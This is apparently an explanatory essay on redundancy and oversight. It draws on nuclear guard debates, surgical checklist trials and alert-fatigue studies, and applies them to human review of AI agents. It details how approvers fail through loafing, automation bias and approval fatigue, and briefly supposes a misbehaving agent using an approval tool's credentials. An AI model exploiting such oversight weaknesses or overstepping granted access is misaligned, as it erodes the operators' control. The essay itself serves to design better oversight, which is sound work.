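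The company could get more from the same four rules by sending her only the actions that at least two of them flag. If the rules err independently, she would receive about 33 actions a day, including nearly all ten harmful ones, and have 14 minutes for each. This works badly if each rule looks for a different kind of harm, because she would never see an action that only one rule can recognise. It also works badly if the rules are nearly identical, because they would tend to flag the same harmless actions.

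### Sagan's "problem of redundancy problem"

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes how redundancy, which means having more than one way of doing the same job, can make a system less safe. Sagan also explains that leaders turn to redundancy after a disaster because they have to show that they are doing something, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

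One of Sagan's arguments is that an added component can itself bring down the whole system. He illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to disable the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. Suppose that each engine fails on 1% of flights, far more often than a real engine does, and that the aircraft can fly on any one of them. An aircraft with one engine then crashes on 1% of flights, and one with two engines on about 0.8%. With three engines it crashes on about 1.2%, because the added risk of a violent failure outweighs the reduced risk of losing all the engines separately. Sagan says that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

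An extra check can do harm, as in the engine example. The beta-factor model leaves this out, since in that model an extra check may achieve little but never makes things worse. For nuclear sites, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and any new guard might be doing so. For the software team, it could be an approval tool that holds its own password to the live database. Every such tool gives an intruder or a misbehaving agent another way in.

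Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more guards can also limit the damage a traitor does. One traitor may be decisive among five guards but probably not among twenty, and a larger force can require two people at every critical post. He also thought outnumbered guards might run away, while a stronger force would stand and fight. But he cited interviews suggesting that some power plants had expanded protection after 2001 by lengthening shifts and hiring in a hurry, which makes each guard less effective.

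Sagan also worried about "social shirking", in which guards relax because others are on duty. He assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the result depends on that assumption by multiplying effectiveness by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

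| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% (Bunn) | Each keeps 95% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a site should stop at two guards, while Bunn's milder one implies that a sixth guard does no harm but adds almost nothing. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and he proposed mock attacks to find out. A company can test reviewers the same way by planting harmful actions and comparing how many get past one, two and three reviewers.

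Sagan's remaining worry was overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. He applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both rubber seals in a booster joint. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that the second seal was a backup for the first. Others explain the launch decision mainly by pressure to keep to the schedule, or by rules that had gradually come to treat the risk as acceptable. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it gave an agent access to customer records because two reviewers now check its work, when both reviewers rely on the same incomplete log.

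Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer. Infiltration by attackers made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The fall in security largely follows from Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that the site's capacity to supervise guards stayed the same however many it hired, which made infiltration more likely with each new guard. The result is still a useful warning for a company that doubles its reviewers and leaves one lead engineer to train and supervise them all.

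Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan, the reason is that one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Similarly, in an approval chain where a lawyer checks the contract and an engineer checks the code, the lawyer can't back up an engineer who misses a bug.

### Perrow and the high-reliability school

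Sagan drew on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

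On this view, a new safeguard is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. In 1966, a safety device at the Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core, as Farnam Street recounts. A safeguard can also do damage while working as intended. For example, a monitor might pause the software team's agent whenever it deletes many records, and one night stop it halfway through moving a customer database. The nightly backup would then run on schedule and overwrite the last good copy with the half-moved data. Engineers who had tested the monitor and the backup separately would have found nothing wrong.

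Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that had very few serious accidents despite running dangerous and complicated operations. They argued that redundancy was part of the reason. On a carrier, many people follow the same landing over several communication channels and correct one another as it happens. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if something was wrong. Constant training and open reporting of mistakes supported these checks.

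Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, made an older argument for redundancy, which Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) applies to weapons programmes. If a defence ministry funds only one project for each need, every project has to succeed, and ensuring that is extremely expensive. Funding two imperfect projects may be a cheaper way to get one that works. Similarly, a company that relies on a single reviewer needs that reviewer to be almost perfect.

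The Berkeley group studied organisations that had run many extra checks safely for years, and their record counters the claim that such checks must eventually backfire. The findings give less support to adding a sign-off in an ordinary company. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't show how many others had used the same methods and failed. Aircraft carrier crews also practise the same operations thousands of times, while an AI agent may get new tools every month. Perrow's theory, by contrast, is hard to refute, because an accident seems to confirm it and a long run without one may be luck.

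The two schools disagree about how far good organisation can compensate for complexity. But a sailor who can see the deck and halt a landing has first-hand information and the authority to act on it, unlike a fifth manager who signs a form.

### When another check is worth adding

An added check is most valuable when it uses information that the existing checks lack. If the current reviewer reads the agent's own summary, a second reader of that summary can't find what the summary leaves out, but a tool that compares the database before and after the change can. The tool can catch less than a second reviewer would and still add as much. In the example with β at 0.25, two similar reviewers who each catch 80% together miss 7.25%. Pairing one of them with an independent check that catches only 64% would do equally well.

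The new check should also fail for different reasons from the existing ones. A person and a monitoring tool may read different records, but if both records pass through one logging service, a fault in that service disables both checks. Jones recommends components with different technologies and makers, in separate places, without shared power or controls. For an AI agent, a company might pair a human reviewer with a fixed limit on how many records the agent can delete in an hour. The limit works equally well at any hour, and the reviewer may notice a danger that nobody thought to set a limit for.

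Adding weak checks can increase variety but reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges on one dataset rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. If any single objection can stop an action, weak judges can't outvote strong ones, but every false objection takes up a reviewer's time.

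Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about computer systems, says that redundancy is worthwhile only if it adds more availability than its complexity takes away, and if the system can reliably detect which of its components are working. For human reviewers, the second condition means testing them with planted problems. A company also needs people with time to act on what the extra check finds. If the software team's rule finds nine harmful actions a day and its engineers have time to investigate five, a further rule that finds the tenth only lengthens the queue. The team would do better to spend the money for that rule on another engineer.

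## Trials of checklists, double checks and warnings

Hospitals are a good place to test whether procedures prevent harm, because they already record deaths, infections and complications. Researchers have studied checklists and on-screen warnings in hospitals, and second checks in laboratory experiments. Some studies measure how often staff complete a step, some measure whether people then work differently, and some measure harm. A procedure can improve the first two without making patients safer.

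### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and count the sponges at the end. The surgeon tells the others how much blood the patient may lose and which steps might surprise them.

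In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

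Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project, support from management, training and a full-time data collector. The researchers also told each local leader where that hospital was falling short. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. Earlier studies had found that this step alone reduces wound infections by 33% to 88%.

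Antibiotics probably explain much of the improvement at one hospital, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% as correct antibiotic use rose from 30% to 96%. They can't explain why complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% at another, where staff were already taking all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure didn't change. The new team briefings might explain that fall, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried them out. Chance might also explain it, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied. The overall results were the same whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff without an observer may still have known about the study.

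A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that surgery was getting safer anyway. Haynes and colleagues kept the study shorter than a year to limit this problem. They decided against randomly assigning operating rooms to use the checklist because they expected staff to carry habits learned from the checklist into other rooms.

### Ontario's mandate

In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months afterwards. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet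 hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from the middle of 2010 onwards.

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, disputes what the Ontario study showed. He argues that it was too small to detect a real fall in deaths, because it covered only three months and included many operations that almost never kill anyone. A fifth of them were on eyes. He also doubts that surgical teams were using the checklist, and compares the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. English hospitals had reported near-universal adoption after a similar mandate, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

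Urbach and colleagues reject the objection about size, and they are right that the study could have detected an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. If Ontario's death rate had fallen by the same proportion, about 400 patients would have died in the later period, but about 700 did. Gawande has a better case if the effect is smaller, because the study's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which can't rule out a useful benefit. Even the observed difference, if the checklist caused it, would mean about one death avoided per 1,700 operations. If the three pauses together took two minutes, teams would spend about 56 hours on them for each death avoided.

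The low-risk operations don't explain the result either. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%. That is about the same proportional fall as in the whole group, and it too could be due to chance. Results were similar for longer and shorter study periods.

It is harder to rule out that teams ticked the boxes without properly doing the checks. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, typically records whether the team has completed the checklist, and nobody in the study watched how teams did it. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special effort or educational programme when they introduced the checklist.

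Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Urbach told the Canadian magazine Healthy Debate that the province's operating rooms already had high standards and that he was not sure a large improvement was realistic. The earlier study is consistent with this. Deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at its four hospitals in high-income countries, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four in poorer countries. However, complications at the high-income hospitals fell by nearly a third, and there was no similar drop in Ontario.

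### Better checklists or better hospitals?

Supporters of the checklist point out that results are better where staff use it properly, but such hospitals and teams may also be better in other ways. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate about this, with Urbach and the American surgeon Justin Dimick on one side and Haynes and Gawande on the other.

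Both sides cite South Carolina, where hospitals could volunteer for a programme of training, coaching and support from other hospitals. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed it and did not fall elsewhere in the state. Haynes and Gawande think this shows what a carefully introduced checklist can achieve. Urbach and Dimick reply that hospitals able to finish a long programme differ from those that drop out or never join, and that the state as a whole showed no effect. The same problem arises at a Dutch hospital, where patients were much less likely to die if staff had completed the whole checklist. A team may leave it incomplete because the patient is bleeding and there is no time.

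Haynes and Gawande accept that motivated teams are most likely to use the checklist well, but say such teams still need a tool. Their best example is Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths among patients admitted without surgery did not fall in the same way, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. This comparison doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the surgical programme.

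Adding training to a checklist does not guarantee better outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Among its 6,935 patients, the death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after. Infections halved after bowel surgery but hardly changed across all operations combined. When researchers examine seven kinds of surgery separately, one may improve by chance. Chance also complicates the results from Ontario's 101 hospitals. After adopting the checklist, six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but chance alone would produce about five such changes.

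### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), tested the checklist with a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the new procedure but chance decides the order. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another over several months. This avoided having some teams in a department use it while others did not, and let the researchers compare operations with and without it while allowing for changes over time.

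Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which teams used all three parts of the checklist. Patients went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. Neither the length of operations nor the total time in the operating room increased significantly.

Urbach and Dimick object that this comparison leaves out 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. Including them raises the later complication rate only to 12.4%. But the two figures imply that the 820 operations had a complication rate of about 15%, also well below the original 19.9%, so something other than completing the checklist must explain part of the fall. The mix of operations may have contributed, since orthopaedic surgery, which has relatively few complications, made up 33% of the first group and 55% of the second. After adjusting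 for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist.

Staff knew when they were using the checklist, and doctors on the same wards recorded the complications. However, the researchers did not tell operating staff which outcomes they would measure. The trial also randomised the order of only five specialties, which gives less protection against chance differences than randomising more specialties would. It is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it supports a fall in complications more strongly than a fall in deaths.

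González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three found fewer complications and about a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low". If each study overstates the effect because better hospitals adopt checklists more fully, combining them gives a more precise estimate that is still too high.

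Few researchers have looked at what happens during the pauses. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described how teams completed the checklist. Among those, the evidence was clearer for better communication and understanding of the case than for fewer complications or deaths.

### Infections in intensive care

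A programme in Michigan tackled a narrower problem: infections caused by bacteria entering the blood through the catheters that intensive care patients often have in a large vein. Peter Pronovost and his colleagues asked roughly a hundred intensive care units to follow five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. A checklist covered these steps, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. After 16 to 18 months, the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day), as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

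The Michigan study also compared infection rates before and after the programme, with no control group. England then ran a version called Matching Michigan in more than 200 units that joined in stages. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) reported that infections in adult units fell by about 60%, to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But infections had been falling before staff received the training, and they did not fall faster afterwards. England had already campaigned for years against hospital infections, which may explain the trend. If Michigan's units were also improving before they joined, the programme's real effect was smaller than the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 suggests.

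In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), the British medical sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and her colleagues give the checklist a modest part in Michigan's success. In their account, hospitals joined partly because others were joining, and the units formed a network whose members put pressure on one another. The programme persuaded staff that infections were a problem they could solve rather than an unavoidable consequence of intensive care. It also gave each unit regular figures on its own infections, so staff could see whether they were succeeding.

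Pronovost co-wrote this explanation after the result was known, and other explanations might also fit the facts. Still, it points to a difference from Ontario that matters for oversight. Michigan's units monitored their infection rates, whereas Ontario published how often hospitals completed the checklist. A hospital can raise its completion rate by ticking more boxes, but it has to prevent infections to lower its infection rate honestly.

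### A childbirth checklist with coaching

The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh tested whether checklists fail only because they are poorly introduced. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 birth centres either to carry on as usual or to use a World Health Organization childbirth checklist with eight months of coaching visits. The trial covered more than 150,000 births, making it far larger than the Norwegian trial.

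Two months after coaching began, observers at a sample of centres saw birth attendants carry out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% at centres without the checklist. After a year, when coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. But the share of births in which the mother or baby died, or the mother had a severe complication, was about the same with the checklist (15.1%) as without it (15.3%).

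The physician Siddhartha Mukherjee, whom Gratzer quotes in *From the Editor*, asked whether attendants had ignored the checklists because they thought they already knew what to do. The observed practices suggest this can't be the whole explanation, although attendants may have worked differently when nobody was watching. Another possibility is that the centres could not deal with the problems the checklist revealed. Measuring a mother's blood pressure only helps her if someone recognises a dangerous reading and can treat her or get her to a hospital in time.

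The trial shows the risk of judging a procedure by whether people follow it. If the researchers had relied only on the observers' figures, they would have concluded that the programme was a success.

### Two people watching the same machine

The calculation in the previous section showed that a second reviewer can be useless if both reviewers look less carefully because the other is there. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Helene Cymek reports an experiment that tested whether people behave this way. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone, and others shared responsibility for checking the automation with a second person. People with a partner checked the automation less often and found fewer of its failures than people who worked alone.

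Psychologists call this social loafing. A pair who loaf may still catch at least as much as one person, since each may catch some of what the other misses. Cymek measured failures found, which is a better measure of oversight than signatures, but her participants had no patients or customers to protect. Professionals might take a shared check more seriously, or loaf more after years in which nothing went wrong.

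The surgical checklist may reduce loafing because the team does it aloud and together. If nobody answers the question about antibiotics, the nurse knows that nobody has confirmed them. In the usual double check of an AI agent's work, two engineers approve the same change at different times, and each can assume that the other read it properly. Having each engineer tell the other what they checked could make that assumption harder.

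### Warnings on a doctor's screen

When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the computer may show a warning about a dangerous drug combination or a reminder that a test is due. Doctors dismiss many of these messages. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as they become more numerous or more often false.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to study why clinicians don't accept reminders. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. About a third of reminders were repeats. How many patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, so being busy was not the main problem.

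If a 30% drop applies each time a reminder is added to a visit, we can work out when more reminders become counterproductive. Take the average number of reminders that a doctor accepts when there is only one per visit as 1 unit. With n reminders, the doctor accepts n × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ units:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each, relative to one | Total accepted, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
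| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

The third reminder adds almost nothing, and the fourth reduces the total. A hospital that adds a minor reminder may therefore cause doctors to miss an important one.

The calculation is valid only if the extra reminders cause the drop. Ancker and colleagues did not assign reminders at random, and patients who trigger many of them tend to have complicated illnesses, which give doctors good reasons to put some things off. Dismissing a reminder can also be the right decision, for example when a patient has already refused the vaccine four times. The study measured doctors' behaviour, so it can't show how many patients came to harm.

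Ancker and colleagues found that doctors' acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it should have if doctors simply became numb to warnings. Removing repeated and uninformative messages may therefore do more good than redesigning warnings to look more alarming.

### How far this carries over to AI

The surgical pilot and the Michigan programme both used checklists of steps that doctors already knew to prevent harm and that staff often missed. In both, local leaders saw figures on their own results, and staff could act on a problem, by moving the antibiotics or stopping a doctor. The Norwegian trial shows that a checklist can reduce complications even in well-funded hospitals. BetterBirth shows that coaching and better practice are not enough by themselves. None of these studies varied these features separately, so we can't tell which ones an organisation could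 leave out.

Some work with AI agents resembles surgery in that the same task is repeated and the common causes of disaster are known. Suppose the software team's agent moves customer records to a new database every week. The engineers could cover the common causes of disaster with a short spoken check: whether someone has tested the backup, who will revoke the agent's credentials if it goes wrong, and which step nobody can undo. The hospital results make it reasonable to expect such a check to help, particularly if the engineers now skip these questions.

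Trials of surgical checklists give less support to a checklist for an AI agent that has just received new tools. Surgeons have had more than a century to learn what kills their patients, while the most dangerous failure of a new agent may be one that nobody has listed. An open question can still bring out a danger that is missing from the list. For example, the surgical checklist has the surgeon describe critical and unexpected steps. This depends on the surgeon knowing the plan, though, and an engineer may not know what the agent will do next.

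Surgical teams also learn quickly whether they have failed, because most complications in these studies appeared within 30 days. An AI system's mistakes can stay hidden for months, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company that can't count failures will be tempted to count completed reviews instead, as Ontario did.

The findings about attention probably apply to AI oversight better than the findings about particular checklists, because they depend less on medical knowledge. A reviewer who receives many similar requests from an AI agent is much like a doctor who receives many reminders. But the reviewer's attention could decline at quite a different rate, since doctors usually know the patient a reminder is about, while an agent's request may concern code the reviewer has never seen.

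AI companies could use the Norwegian design to measure the effect of adding a second reviewer. A company with twenty software teams could make the change one team at a time, in random order, while planting harmless copies of dangerous actions throughout. It could then compare how many of these each team caught before and after the change, how many good actions reviewers wrongly blocked, and how many hours they spent.

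## People approving what AI systems do

When organisations add a procedure to an AI system, they most often require a person to approve its output or action. For example, a recruiter confirms a shortlist, a radiologist signs a reading, or an engineer clicks "approve" before an agent runs a command. Approvers are supposed to catch the system's mistakes without blocking its good work. To do this, they need information, time, competence, authority and a reason to disagree.

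### What an approver needs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers pick out signs of trouble from everything else the system produces. Overseers have to receive the signs in time, notice them and understand what they mean. To act on the signs, they also need authority, skill, willingness and a practical way to intervene at that moment.

Suppose the software team's agent asks to run a script called "cleanup". If the prompt shows only the script's name, nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. If the prompt shows the code, an engineer may see that one line deletes a table of customer addresses, but a marketing analyst using the same agent probably won't. The engineer may have forty other requests waiting, or no authority to stop work that another team ordered. Even if she has the time and the authority, refusing will delay tonight's release. Her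 manager will ask about the delay, but nobody will give her credit for preventing the deletion.

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about government offices that adopt AI to save time. He wants agencies to test whether officials can realistically scrutinise outputs under time pressure, and whether they still notice failures after using a system for a long time. He also wants officials to be able to override the system in practice. An official who has to write a two-page justification each time they overrule a benefits algorithm will seldom do it.

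### Experiments with biased and mistaken advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An engineer who approves a harmful command makes an error of commission, while one who never opens the log because no alarm has sounded risks an error of omission.

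The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

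The researchers randomly gave the professionals no AI, a "fair" AI or a "generic" one. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality. The generic AI used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, and neither had much influence on individual choices. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

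Yet this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI didn't remove their nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one, so human review added the participants' biases without filtering out the AI's.

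The experiment gave participants little reason to overrule the discriminatory AI. Most would have earned more by following either system every time, so anyone who overruled the discriminatory one out of fairness could expect to lose money. Nobody had told them that preventing discrimination was their job. The 13 participants interviewed later put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment shows that adding a person and a warning isn't enough. A bank that trained its staff to look for bias and rewarded them for finding it might get better results, but the experiment didn't test this. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their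 performance and possible biases.

Radiologists in another experiment relied on AI far more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

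The difference between the two experiments may come from what people believe a machine is good at. The recruiters and bankers thought they could judge an individual applicant better than an AI could, while a radiologist may reasonably suspect that software has detected something in the image. In an older experiment that the same paper cites, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person. If the same is true of approvers, a human colleague's mistaken summary could mislead them as badly as an agent's.

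People may also approve what an AI suggests because disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts often make refusing harder than accepting. An engineer can accept a command with one click, but if she refuses it she may have to explain why and find another way to finish the task.

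Giving approvers more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that people show the bias even when they have only one task. The difficulty of checking the output may matter more. For example, extra time won't help an engineer who can't see which database a command will change.

Training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice without making them more likely to follow correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they showed no similar advantage in following correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

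### Making reviewers think first

One remedy is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. A radiologist, for example, would record her own reading of a scan, then look at the AI's and decide whether to change her mind. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance.

This procedure also produces a record of whether the AI's advice helps. *Stuck on Suggestions* recommends measuring automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans and get 850 right on their own. After seeing the AI's readings, they correct 90 of their mistakes but change 30 right answers to wrong ones, and finish with 910 right. If they had corrected only 20 mistakes, they would have finished with 840, and the AI would have made them less accurate.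 A hospital that records only the final readings can't tell whether the AI helped.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they were told how it worked and used it over several rounds.

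People's earlier experience with an AI also seems to affect how well they catch its errors. Spatola found that people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on ones that helped them deliberate. When the assistants later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Short trials of human review are therefore open to doubt, because a reviewer who does well in the first week may have stopped checking by the tenth.

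Thinking first is harder with an agent than with a diagnosis, because an engineer can't predict each of the 200 commands an agent will choose. But before the agent starts, she could write down which tables the job should change and roughly how many records it should touch. If the agent then asks to alter a table that isn't on her list, she has a specific reason to stop it. Writing the list takes time, so the team would probably reserve it for jobs that could do serious damage.

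### Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued from evidence of this kind that people mostly can't do what oversight policies require of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that couldn't otherwise defend an inaccurate benefits algorithm can say that a caseworker makes the final decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the caseworker takes the blame instead of the officials who bought it and the company that sold it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they relied on would work.

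His argument implies that an approval step can do harm even if it catches some errors. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 10% of claims and caseworkers correct a fifth of these errors, which lowers the rate to 8%. If the old manual process wrongly refused only 5%, and the agency could introduce the algorithm only because it promised human review, claimants are worse off than before.

Human oversight sometimes works, and organisations can design and test it. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. It proposes that the AI Act require tests of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for organisations to record what each overseer monitors, which signals they receive, when they should intervene and what they have the power to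 do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility and that each might leave the job to the other.

Filling in a template can expose a gap like that, but it can't show that oversight works once someone has closed the gap. The four cases applied the template on paper, and nobody planted errors or counted how many the overseers caught. Without such a test, a completed template could even make a weak arrangement look well considered, which is what Green objects to. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that the real-time oversight they mainly discuss may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

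Green and his critics disagree less about testing than about what an agency should do without it. Green thinks an agency shouldn't count on caseworkers to make an algorithm safe if nobody has measured whether they catch its errors. The experiments support him, because the Joint Research Centre's professionals and Dratsch's radiologists failed in almost opposite ways, and an agency has no good way of guessing which group its own staff will resemble.

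### What approval rates can't show

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has produced the largest published record of people approving an agent's actions. In its usual manual mode, the tool asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

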